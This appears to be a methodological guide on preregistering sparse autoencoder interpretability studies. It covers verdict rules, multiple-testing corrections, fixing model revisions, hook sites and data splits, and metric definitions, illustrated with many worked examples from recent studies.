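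The same approach works for choosing a measurement. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *HiPACE*) studied absorption, in which an SAE represents a concept such as fruit and its members (apple, banana, pear) by one shared direction. Their preregistered measure turned out to depend mainly on the number of members. They therefore developed a new one on 50 families of concepts, froze it and the filters for selecting families, and applied it to unseen families. The predicted correlation appeared at two layers, with values of −0.68 and −0.93 on the original families and −0.61 and −0.91 on the new ones. None of 500 random regroupings gave a correlation as strong. This is good evidence for the new measure, although the filters left only 41 of the 80 new families at the second layer. It doesn't support the claim they originally preregistered.

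How much data to use for selection is also a choice. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divided 15 text variants between selection and evaluation in four ways. Reliability was 0.80 with five variants for selection and 0.68 with ten, at least partly because using ten left fewer for evaluation. A team that tried several splits and kept the one with the best result would again be selecting on the result.

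### A verdict for every outcome

A simple way to decide a claim is to compare a confidence interval for the effect with the materiality threshold, the smallest effect that matters under the plan. There are four possible verdicts, much like those in the preregistered SAE study *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026). The examples below use a difference between two recipes and a threshold of 0.02.

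| 95% interval | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly above the threshold | 0.025 to 0.045 | Supported |
| Wholly below it | 0.004 to 0.012 | Not supported |
| Straddles or touches it | 0.019 to 0.043 | Inconclusive |
| No valid comparison | The baseline SAEs fail to train | Undefined |

Five paired seeds would give the third interval if their differences averaged 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.010, since the half-width is 2.78 × 0.010/√5 ≈ 0.012. The difference is clearly above zero but may be slightly too small to matter, and more seeds could settle whether it is.

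There can be a real effect even when the verdict is "not supported". The second interval also excludes zero, but every value in it is too small to matter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether language models follow stated scoring rules, reported a similar case. One effect was statistically detectable, at 0.062 with an interval from 0.029 to 0.095, but the whole interval lay below a limit of 0.20 set in advance, so the verdict on its practical size was a clear no. If the interval lies wholly below zero, the verdict is again "not supported", and the team should also report that the effect was in the opposite direction.

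The threshold should be based on how the claim will be used, such as the gain that would justify switching recipes. Setting it after seeing the pilot's effect makes it easy to choose a value that the main run will probably clear. The threshold also can't be much smaller than the uncertainty in the study's estimate, or nearly every result will be inconclusive.

The verdict is "undefined" when the comparison itself fails, not when the prediction turns out to be wrong. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) likewise judges whether a run was valid separately from whether it supported the hypothesis. The plan has to list the conditions for an "undefined" verdict in advance, or a team could use it to discard an unwelcome result.

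Verdict rules written in words often overlap or leave gaps. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, a hypothesis is supported if the interval excludes zero in the predicted direction and refuted if the interval lies inside a band of negligible effects. A small effect measured precisely could meet both conditions. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had a gap. Its preregistration gave a general rule for failure and two special cases. An interval from −0.048 to 0.063 met the general rule but neither special case, so the claim could be read as either failed or inconclusive. The team followed the general rule, which its analysis code already implemented, and disclosed the difference. Running the code on invented intervals, with at least one for each possible position, would expose most such problems before the freeze.

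### Several hypotheses

Most studies test more than one hypothesis. The plan should name one primary hypothesis, which decides the main claim, and label the others secondary. A successful secondary hypothesis can be worth reporting, but it can't replace a failed primary one.

If support for any one of several hypotheses would count as success for the study, the plan needs a correction for multiple tests. Holm's method orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For three tests, the limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The method keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The plan also has to specify which tests belong together. For example, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction study in robotics, applies Holm's method within each preregistered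 family of tests but not across families.

A correction for p-values doesn't automatically apply to a verdict based on intervals. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered intervals as primary but specified a correction for p-values, so the researchers had to decide afterwards which tests the correction covered, though no verdict changed. A simple alternative is to widen the intervals, for example from 95% to 98.3% for each of three hypotheses.

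Small samples can make a positive verdict impossible. With five paired seeds, the smallest one-sided p-value from an exact sign-flip test is 1/2⁵, or about 0.031. This passes at 0.05, but with two hypotheses Holm's method requires at least one p-value of 0.025 or less, so neither hypothesis could pass. Researchers therefore have to choose the hypotheses before the number of seeds.

No correction for multiple tests is needed when every test must succeed for the claim to hold. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) required each hypothesis about small language models to hold in all nine combinations of model size and training length. Cacioli also didn't correct across the four hypotheses, arguing that each addressed a different prediction. This is reasonable if readers treat them as separate claims, although the fourth largely restated the first. The third required more than half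 of the item–seed pairs to show a steady increase in each of the nine combinations, but one combination reached only 48%. Cacioli calls this hypothesis "partially confirmed", but it failed the registered criterion.

### What the pilot may decide

Researchers can use a pilot to decide almost anything about the main run, including the hypothesis. Cacioli's pilot used one newly trained model and one existing one. Naming an object again made the new model more likely to repeat the name, the opposite of what young children's word learning would suggest. Cacioli registered this reversed effect as a hypothesis, then trained 45 new models and found it in all nine combinations. This was a fair test because none of those models existed during the pilot.

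A pilot can't supply data for the test. A claim about a training recipe needs SAEs trained with new seeds, and a claim about latents needs new documents. If the claim covers language models in general, new seeds on the pilot's model aren't enough. The team should disclose which models, text and settings the pilot used, how many variants were tried, what the team found and which choices the pilot influenced, including any hypotheses the team dropped.

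The same goes for earlier looks at the test data, even if nobody called them a pilot. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) used 79 word pairs to set the strength of an intervention and 173 others, with no words in common, to evaluate it. It reports that earlier results on the full set were already known. The split stops the 79 pairs from inflating the score directly, but the earlier results could still have influenced the design. Public SAEs carry a similar risk because a team may have read about a latent before predicting what it does.

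### Two studies that missed some of their predictions

Neither of these studies uses SAEs, but both test numeric predictions about language models' internals. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases where a model writes a wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation. They asked which layers write the sign, and whether subtracting a "sign direction" there would flip it. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the numeric thresholds for their predictions, and held out 2,253 for testing. For each of five models, they fixed six predictions and their thresholds before computing any held-out results for that model. They withdrew one threshold before measurement, leaving 29 predictions to score.

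| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The total of 23 out of 29 combines predictions and bars that differ between models, so it is not a success rate for a single claim. For example, the share of determinant errors that had to arise late in the network was 40% for Mistral and 80% for Phi. Agarwal and colleagues disclose that they ran the models in sequence and used lessons from earlier ones to set later bars. The total also includes a Llama steering test that they label exploratory; without it, the count is 22 out of 28. Phi and Mistral each passed the late-layer test on one task and narrowly missed on the other, but Phi's result counts as confirmed and Mistral's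 as a near miss. The researchers say that Phi's frozen plan required its results to be pooled.

The paper is also inconsistent about which Gemma layers the team froze. The main text says the team froze layers 58 and 60 using the first batch of cases. The appendix on preregistration says the frozen layers were 55 and 58, and that the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. If the appendix is right, Gemma's main steering results come from layers chosen with the help of the test data.

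The central claim still holds despite these problems because one counterexample is enough to support it. In Phi, 94.7% of the held-out determinant errors arose late in the network, but steering flipped only 6 of 145 (4.1%), below the predicted maximum of 10%. But the claim holds only for the steering strengths tested. When the researchers later adjusted the strength for each case, about half of Phi's errors flipped.

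*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examines whether different measures of a chatbot's confidence agree when a user challenges its answer. The preregistered pilot tested two hypotheses. The first was that a linear probe would predict correctness after misleading persuasion better than the model's stated confidence. The second was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's estimate would not. Both missed their preregistered thresholds. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and stated confidence fell by 0.17. The plan already specified that, in this case, the study would continue with no surviving hypothesis. Tran reports the failures and labels all later results exploratory, apart from two further preregistered studies.

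Those two studies tested whether a model corrects a persistent error when the user's message doesn't supply the answer. Under their rule, a correction rate of 15% or more for any such message would count against the claim that these messages rarely work. Every observed rate was below 15%, but Tran points out that this is weaker than showing that the true rate is below 15%. In one group, 6 of 61 errors were corrected, a rate of 9.8% with an interval reaching 19.8%, which would be inconclusive under the four-way rule with a 15% threshold. Tran later tested about 300 new errors in each of two models. The intervals were entirely below 15% for asking again, starting a new chat and offering the option to abstain, but still included 15% for a message that prompted the model without giving an answer.

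## Fixing the model revision, the hook site, the corpus and the split

A plan can state its claim and verdict rule exactly and still leave the team free to run the test on several models, tensors and texts. To prevent this, the team has to describe each input precisely enough that someone else could load the same weights, read the same tensor and feed in the same tokens. Vague descriptions also hide honest mistakes. Activations from the wrong place usually have the right shape, so the code runs without an error and produces plausible numbers.

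### The model

Most open language models are hosted on Hugging Face, in repositories with names such as google/gemma-2-2b. Code that loads a model by name alone gets whatever files are on the repository's main branch that day, and the owner can replace the weights, configuration or tokenizer without changing the name. Two teams that run the same code a month apart may therefore study different models. Specifying a commit hash prevents this, because the version-control system Git computes the hash from the files and their history, so any change to the files produces a new hash. Pythia's developers publish checkpoints from different training steps as branches with names such as "step1000". The files on a branch can change, so a plan should give both the step and the hash.

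*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives the full hash of the model studied, Gemma-4-31B-it. Richards gives a full hash for the text but, at least in the paper, only repository names for Gemma 2 2B and its SAE.

A study's result can depend on which training step it examines. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention heads that look mainly at the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. This attention became strong at around step 1,000 of 143,000. A study at step 512 could therefore report in good faith that Pythia lacks heads that a study a few thousand steps later would find. The paper also shows how easily a step can be left out of a description. It counts 16 steps but lists the 12 published up to step 1,000, then 1,000 again, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Only 15 of these are different, so the second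 1,000 is probably a mistake for another number.

Pythia-70M and Pythia-70M-deduped have similar names but are different models, the second trained on a version of the corpus with duplicates removed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses public SAEs for both. The two models' activations have the same number of dimensions, so an SAE made for one will accept activations from the other. The same is true of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a Gemma model, which Google marks "pt" and "it". The tokenizer needs its own entry in the plan even when it comes from the model's repository, because the code usually loads it separately and will take the latest version unless the researcher specifies another.

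The same weights can also give slightly different activations at different numerical precisions. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. This rounding makes exact ties much more likely. When Sion compared Gemma's scores for two possible answers, 11 of 4,800 development items and 9 of 4,800 test items were exact ties, which the frozen rule excluded.

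An SAE that keeps only its k largest latents has a similar problem at its cutoff. Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Reducing one active latent in the earlier layer by 10% changed which latents were active in the later layer in 19–25% of cases. Li didn't test rounding, but a change of precision could plausibly swap latents near the cutoff in the same way. Some studies use fewer than 16 bits. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 8-bit quantization, which stores numbers more coarsely to save memory and can't be inferred from the model's name.

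Library versions can matter too. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a conflict between hooks, which are functions that run when the model reaches a given layer and can read or change its activations. According to the paper, from version 4.40, Hugging Face's transformers library attaches its own hooks to every layer when asked for the model's hidden states. If the researcher has also attached hooks to those layers, the two sets can call each other in an endless loop, and the program may crash or silently return NaN (not a number) values. A lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, gives readers the information they need to reproduce or avoid such a problem. The plan should also state the hardware, since Richards claims bit-for-bit repeatability only on Apple's graphics processors, the only type used in that study.

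### The hook site

"Layer 8 of GPT-2 small" could mean the residual stream before block 8, the stream after block 8, or the stream after the eighth block, which is block 7 when the count starts at zero. To see which of these coincide, write h(L) for the stream entering block L. The block adds its own output to the stream, so

h(L + 1) = h(L) + (what block L adds)

Block L − 1 therefore outputs h(L), which is also the input to block L. The first and third readings of "layer 8" refer to the same tensor, and the second refers to the tensor one block later.

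Libraries label these places differently. Hugging Face returns a list called hidden_states, whose entry 0 is the embeddings, before any block has run, so the list has one more entry than the model has blocks. On the Hugging Face forum, the post *Last layer hidden state* counts 13 entries for GPT-2's 12 blocks, and *Embeddings from llama2* prints 33 for a Llama 2 model with 32 blocks. SAELens uses the names from TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations, in which "resid_pre" is the stream before a block and "resid_post" is the stream after it. With ordinary PyTorch hooks or the nnsight library, the researcher selects a block, also numbered from zero, and chooses its input or output.

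| Place in GPT-2 small | Entry in hidden_states | SAELens name |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 0 | 0 | blocks.0.hook_resid_pre |
| Between blocks 7 and 8 | 8 | blocks.7.hook_resid_post or blocks.8.hook_resid_pre |
| Between blocks 8 and 9 | 9 | blocks.8.hook_resid_post or blocks.9.hook_resid_pre |
| After block 11, before the final normalisation | none | blocks.11.hook_resid_post |
| After the final normalisation | 12 | a separate site |

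A researcher who wants the output of block 8 and takes entry 8 gets the output of block 7. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* avoids this ambiguity by stating that the output of block 19, counting from zero, is entry 20. The criterion for choosing this block, a relative depth of 0.7, would not have identified it on its own. The model has 28 blocks, and 0.7 × 28 is 19.6, which gives block 19 if rounded down and block 20 if rounded to the nearest integer.

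The last entry of the list breaks the pattern. *Last layer hidden state* asks whether GPT-2's final hidden state is taken before or after the model's last normalisation, which rescales the stream before the model predicts a token. Hugging Face's implementation takes it after, so the list doesn't contain the raw output of the last block. Sion saved that output separately and kept the normalised vector too.

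An SAE's identifier may not specify the hook site. According to the page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a set of SAEs for a Gemma 3 model, the identifier SAELens requires won't always be a hook point. The SAE in Richards's study has the path "layer_12/width_16k/average_10_82", which gives the layer, the width and an average L0 of about 82, but not whether the SAE reads the residual stream before or after the block. The L0 still belongs in the plan, since Google released several SAEs of different sparsity for each site.

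Normalisation can go wrong in the SAE as well as in the model. Li trained SAEs on activations adjusted by a mean and a scale computed from a sample set aside before training. Feeding these SAEs raw activations gives the wrong latents. TransformerLens can also change a model's weights on loading so that everything written to the residual stream has a mean of zero. In models such as GPT-2, this changes the activations but not the predictions, so the plan should include the loading options.

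The description also has to include the token positions. Sion read the last token of the prompt, a formatting marker just before the answer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* used the same block for two tasks, but averaged the activations over certain identifiers in the response for one and read only the token holding the answer letter for the other.

A team can check most of these settings at once by running the SAE on a small fixed sample and measuring the share of variance it fails to reconstruct. For one public pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, Li found 12.5% at layer 3 and 14.8% at layer 4, on 512 held-out positions. If the plan records the expected figure and a tolerance, a much higher result is a reason to stop before the main run and look for a wrong site, scale or model. A study that changes activations should also read and write them through the same hook. *How Transformers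 Reject Wrong Answers* discarded one model's results as an artefact of how its code handled that model's blocks, and its corrected code uses the same hook for both steps.

### The text

A preregistration needs to identify the dataset by repository, configuration and commit hash, as it does the model, and list every step between the raw files and the tokens. Richards gives most of these details. The study uses a stated revision of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles stored one line at a time. Richards joined the lines back into articles, sampled articles with seed 42, tokenised them with Gemma's tokenizer, kept the first 64 tokens of each and dropped any that were shorter. These steps limit the result to the openings of encyclopedia articles, since every activation comes from the first 64 tokens, perhaps two or three sentences.

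The activation at a token depends on the tokens before it, so context length matters. Li worked with sequences of 2,048 tokens and measured one position in each. An SAE trained on such sequences may behave differently on 64-token passages, even if both come from the same documents.

Many tokenizers put a special start-of-sequence token before the text. In *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input*, another forum post, a user read the first position of Llama 2 and got the same vector for every sentence. Each position in Llama 2 can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first one never receives any of the text. If an SAE trains on this token in 64-token passages, one in every 64 activations is the same vector. The plan should specify whether the token is present, whether it counts towards the context length and whether the SAE trains on it. If the token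 counts towards a limit of 64, the last position holds the 63rd token of the text. Rules for leaving out tokens at evaluation belong with the exclusion rules.

The plan also needs the shuffle seed. Li trained two runs from the same initial weights on data in different orders, which isolates the effect of order. When the data are streamed, the seed may not be enough to recover the order, because the program usually shuffles within a buffer of limited size. The resulting order also depends on the buffer size and the number of data files.

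The token budget should be a number with a unit. Li gives 199,999,488 activations, which is 200 million rounded down to a multiple of 2,048. The same comparison includes six public pairs of SAEs. Four had budgets of 8.2 billion tokens, about 41 times Li's figure, one had 2 billion, and one had no stated budget. Token and activation counts are equal only if the team uses every token exactly once.

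Activations for a large corpus take up a lot of space, so teams often publish the text and the code to recreate the activations instead. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) archives its data splits and the protocols of its frozen experiments in a fixed release, but its scripts regenerate the activations and retrain the SAEs on first use. Rerunning the scripts is a good test of the procedure, but it's less useful for checking a claim about particular latents, because small numerical differences during training may produce different latents.

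### Splitting by document

Tokens from one document share its topic, its author and often whole phrases, and each activation carries information about the tokens before it. A random split of tokens therefore puts near-copies on both sides. If 10% of tokens go to the test set at random, 99% of test tokens have at least one neighbour in the data used for training or selection, since the chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is 0.1², or 1%. The team should instead assign whole documents to each side of the split before packing them into fixed-length sequences, because a packed sequence can contain the end of one document and the start of the next.

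When a study makes several items from one source, it should split the data by source rather than by document. Sion generated 16 variants of each problem and kept all 16 on the same side of every split. The 8,664 usable responses in one arm of *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* come from 1,508 groups of prompts, nearly six responses per group, so splitting by response would put the same prompts in both sets. Confidence intervals should also be computed by resampling whole sources, because treating the 8,664 related responses as independent would probably make the intervals too narrow.

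The right unit for the split also depends on the claim. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* chooses latents separately for each prompt, using five rewritten versions of it, and tests them on ten others. This suits a claim about further rewrites of that prompt, but it wouldn't support a claim that the latents work on new prompts.

Splitting by document doesn't help if the same document appears twice under different names. Legal disclaimers, the example in the previous section, are especially prone to this because websites copy them word for word. Suppose that k copies of a disclaimer each go to the selection set or the test set with equal probability. The chance that both sets get at least one copy is

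1 − 2^(1 − k)

which is 50% for two copies and 94% for five. A team should therefore remove duplicates before splitting. Exact copies are easy to find by hashing the text after standardising spaces and capitals. For near-copies, the plan has to define similarity, for example as the share of eight-word sequences two documents have in common, along with a threshold and a rule for which copy to keep. A looser threshold removes more documents and can change the result, so choosing it after seeing the test scores would be another form of selection.

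The team then splits the documents into separate sets for SAE training, latent selection and the final test. Overlap between the selection and test sets is the most harmful because it introduces selection bias into the test score. Overlap between the SAE training and test sets is usually a smaller problem because the SAE isn't trained on the labels, but it can inflate reconstruction scores, especially with a small corpus. A team using a public SAE may be unable to rule out this second kind of overlap and should disclose that.

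Researchers can also use the selection set to make other choices, such as which layer to study. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* divided 1,800 prompts into 1,200 for training its classifiers, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. It chose the layer using the original validation prompts and froze the classifiers before testing any rewritten prompt.

### Richards's study: a site mismatch found in time

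Richards asked whether a geometric quantity called holonomy is larger in planes built from active latents. If someone carries a set of reference directions around a small closed loop in a curved space, keeping them as parallel as possible, the directions can come back rotated. Holonomy is this rotation. Richards divided it by the loop's area to compare loops of different sizes.

The study used the residual stream after block 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and measured lengths and angles by how block 13 transforms small changes to that stream. Each base point was the activation at the end of one 64-token passage, and at each one Richards built three kinds of plane. An active plane uses the decoder directions of two latents active at that point, the strongest pair that isn't nearly parallel. A mixed plane pairs one active latent with a randomly chosen inactive one, and a random plane uses two random directions.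 With 390 base points, three kinds of plane and two matched sizes, the study made 2,340 measurements.

Before the main run, Richards had to estimate how much holonomy varies to choose the number of base points. The first frozen design took this variance from the stream before the layer, but the SAE's latents are defined on the stream after it. Both have 2,304 dimensions, so the code would have run without an error. The number of base points needed is proportional to the variance, so an estimate half the true size would have led to half as many as needed. Richards noticed the mismatch before observing any data from the main sample and measured the variance again at the correct site, which used up the points reserved for the pilot but no others. Richards then recalculated the sample size and froze the design again.

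The materiality threshold was a 25% increase in holonomy, which is log 1.25, or 0.223, on the log scale of the analysis. The prediction was that active planes would exceed mixed ones by more than this, but they had about a quarter less holonomy, with a 95% interval from 14% to 36% less. On the log scale, the difference was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. The prediction failed under the four-way verdict rule.

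Richards also calls the reversal material, but the interval does not support that. On a log scale, a 20% decrease is the same size as a 25% increase, and the interval includes decreases smaller than 20%. The direction of the reversal is clear in this sample, but its size could be on either side of the threshold.

The study was also less likely to confirm its prediction than its stated power suggests. Richards chose the sample size to give 90% power to detect an effect equal to the threshold, a 25% increase. If this means distinguishing that effect from zero, as it usually does, the threshold is about 3.24 standard errors above zero. But a positive verdict required the whole interval to lie above the threshold. For a 90% chance of that, the true effect would have to be another 3.24 standard errors higher, at twice the threshold on the log scale, which is an increase of 1.25² − 1, or 56%. With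 a true increase of exactly 25%, the verdict would almost always have been inconclusive. This doesn't affect the negative result, but anyone copying the design should calculate power for the verdict they hope to reach.

A second hypothesis, that holonomy grows with the size of the activation's component in the plane, also failed, with an estimate of −0.094 and an interval from −0.227 to 0.039. A third was that holonomy rises from random to mixed to active planes. Testing it required planes of all three kinds with components of similar size, but the components in random planes were much too small. Richards left this hypothesis undefined, as the plan required, and compared only the active and mixed planes.

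Richards planned to measure how unusual each point was using the covariance of the activations, but 390 points are too few to give a usable covariance matrix in 2,304 dimensions. Richards therefore used the plan's fallback, which was based on nearest neighbours. Running the analysis on synthetic data of the planned size would have exposed the problem before the freeze.

The reversal is still unexplained. Active and mixed planes differ in the strength of their latents as well as in how many are active, so Richards doesn't conclude that meaning reduces holonomy. A check after the freeze found that a measure of how much the loop distorted the reference directions accounted for 40% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes. That measure may include the rotation itself, which would make some association automatic. A measure limited to stretching and shear accounted for 14%, and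 its more robust interval included zero. The study is a single-author preprint on one layer of one model.

### "Before the Choice": a test set used once

Sion used probes rather than SAEs, but the same data handling would suit either. The study tested whether a model's activations just before it answers contain information about the option it is about to reject. Each problem described a small network of states with two possible first moves, A and B. After the model chose one, a probe had to identify the second state on the other path from six candidates. The probe scored only if it was right on both problems in a matched pair, so independent guessing would succeed 1 time in 36, or about 2.8%.

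An early check found a leak that no choice of split could have fixed. The original target was the last state on the rejected path. In all 300 pilot problems, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it by looking for the smallest number. Sion changed the target before measuring any activations.

Sion then generated a development set and a locked test set from different seeds, each with 300 families of 16 variants. The sets shared no families, state names or prompts. Sion used the development set to choose the layer and the probe's settings. On the validation families, the best probe scored 0.030, which was worse than the 0.156 scored by a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's own choice, with no activations. Sion still froze the probe and its thresholds and ran the test once.

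The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs from 200 families, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.038, and the text baseline scored 0.195. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, but it beat only one, which had scored zero. Sion recorded the hypothesis as not met and ruled out using the test set again for any later method. All the follow-up work used development data and is labeled exploratory.

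The lock depended on procedure and honesty. Sion says that it was not encryption and would not have stopped an administrator. The archived logs list four accesses to the test pool, so "once" means that the evaluation ran once, not that the files were opened only once. Sion also reports that a first attempt to record the test activations failed because of a wrong file path, before the model had processed anything.

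The probe represented each candidate by the fixed embedding of its label. In the follow-up, Sion found that with these embeddings it couldn't reliably identify even states named in the prompt. The probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents the rejected path. Because this check needed only the development set, Sion could have run it before the freeze and saved the test set for a probe capable of passing.

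The next design included such a check. The probe first had to identify a state on the chosen path with at least 80% accuracy. One version failed at 40%, and a later version trained on more data reached 89%. On the rejected path, in the condition that best ruled out shortcuts, the later version was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance (50%, p = 0.18). Sion decided against generating another locked test set because about 600 new families would have given only a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small.

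## Fixing the metrics, the baselines and the exclusion rules

Two teams can run the same SAE on the same tokens and report different values for the same metric, because the metric's usual name doesn't fully specify the calculation. A plan therefore has to fix how the team will compute each metric, which baselines it will use, and which runs, latents, tokens and test items it will exclude.

### What the usual metrics compute

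Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E is an average over tokens. The value is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activation. It can also be negative: one of their own set-ups averaged −0.017.

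The formula divides one average by another. Computing the ratio for each token and then averaging can give a very different answer if even one token is an outlier. Suppose the first token in a 64-token passage has a squared distance of 1,000 from the average activation and a squared error of 1, while each of the other 63 has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.3. Dividing the averages gives 1 − 19.9/1,063, or 0.98. Averaging the ratios gives 1 − 0.30, or 0.70.

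Loss recovered, also called the cross-entropy loss score, measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the activations. If the model's loss is a normally, b with the SAE's output in place and c with the activations removed, the score is

(c − b) / (c − a)

"Removed" can mean setting the activations to zero or to their average. Suppose a is 3.0, b is 3.2, and c is 12.0 with zeros and 8.0 with averages. The score is 0.978 with zeros and 0.960 with averages, so the unrecovered part almost doubles even though the SAE hasn't changed.

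*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes loss recovered as the increase in loss from using the SAE divided by the increase from using zeros. That is (b − a)/(c − a), or one minus the usual score, and would give 0.022 in this example. This may only be a wording error, since the paper describes its results as similar to others in the literature. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) define the score in words but omit the reference loss c. Both studies used SAEBench, so a reader who knows which version they ran can look up the definition of c in the code.

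The plan should specify whether L0, the average number of active latents per token, refers to the training target or the value measured on the test text. These can differ for a BatchTopK SAE, which chooses its latents across a whole batch during training. It then switches to a fixed activation threshold, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) explains.

Researchers often compare the reconstruction error of SAEs at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this can favour the wrong SAE. They made artificial activations from 50 known features, with about 11 active at a time, and built an SAE directly from the true features. When they limited it to 5 active latents, its mean squared error was 4.88. A trained SAE with the same limit reached a lower error, 2.73, by mixing correlated features in its latents. Reconstruction at a fixed L0 is therefore a poor primary metric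 for a claim that latents match the model's features. Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that most SAEs in common use have an L0 below it.

Probing accuracy is the share of test items that a probe classifies correctly using only k latents. It depends on how the researcher picks those latents and combines their activations across a prompt. Korznikov and colleagues pick the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried both this method and a penalty-based one in a 2025 Google DeepMind progress update, and got similar results. They also compared reading one fixed token with taking each latent's highest activation in the prompt.

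The average over tasks also needs a definition. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* describes SAEBench's probing metric as covering 35 yes-or-no tasks, while Chanin describes it as using 5 datasets. Both can be right, because a dataset with several categories provides several tasks. But averaging over the 35 tasks gives more weight to datasets with more tasks, while averaging over the 5 datasets weights them equally.

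Papers differ most on the automated interpretability score, which depends on what the judge model has to predict from a latent's description.

| Study | What the judge predicts | Score | Value from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Whether each of 100 passages activates the latent | Accuracy | 0.5 |
| Heap and colleagues | Whether the tokens marked in a passage are ones that activate the latent | AUC | 0.5 |
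| Smith and colleagues | How strong the latent's highest activation in a passage is | Rank correlation | 0 |

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the description is useless in the first two studies and fairly informative in the last. The judges also differ. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini on 200 randomly chosen latents, and Heap and colleagues used a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B on 100 latents per SAE. A plan should specify the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, the number of latents, the seed used to sample them, and the source of the passages. The source matters because random passages that don't activate a latent are usually easier to rule out than passages on a related topic.

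Smith and colleagues raise a further problem with averaging. A plain average counts every latent equally, even if one fires on half of all tokens and another on one in 10,000. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency,

Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires and sᵢ is its score. The frequencies add up to L0, so this is the score of a typical active latent. Suppose 16,000 latents each fire on one token in 10,000 and have an accuracy of 0.9, while another 100 fire on half of all tokens and have an accuracy of 0.5. The plain average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.51. About 52 latents are active on an average token, and the judge can do no better than guess for 50 of them.

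### One primary metric, with its code

The plan should rank metrics, as it does hypotheses, by naming one as primary. Otherwise, the team can lead with whichever metric comes out best. The team should also report the other metrics in full.

The primary metric has to measure what the claim is about. Explained variance suits a claim about reconstruction, but it can't show that latents have clear meanings. The metric also has to be steady enough across seeds to detect an effect the size of the materiality threshold, which rules out some of the metrics in Chanin's audit.

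Naming the benchmark isn't enough to identify the metric. Chanin notes that SAEBench added a second version of sparse probing, sae-probes, after the SAEBench paper came out, so "SAEBench sparse probing" could now mean either version. The team should publish the evaluation code at a fixed commit, with the configuration file and the score it gives for one public SAE, so that anyone can check that their installation gives the same score. The code also records choices that the written plan may leave out, such as how to average, how to break ties and what to do with a latent that never fires on the test text.

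### Why a good score needs a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each artificial activation by summing about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder column was above 0.8.

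When every feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

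The 9% figure also depends on the denominator. The recovered features were almost all among the most common ones, and under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations. An SAE that recovers 9% of the features may therefore account for more than half of what is active on a typical input, though it would miss nearly every rare feature. The result is also limited because the artificial features were active independently of each other, unlike real ones.

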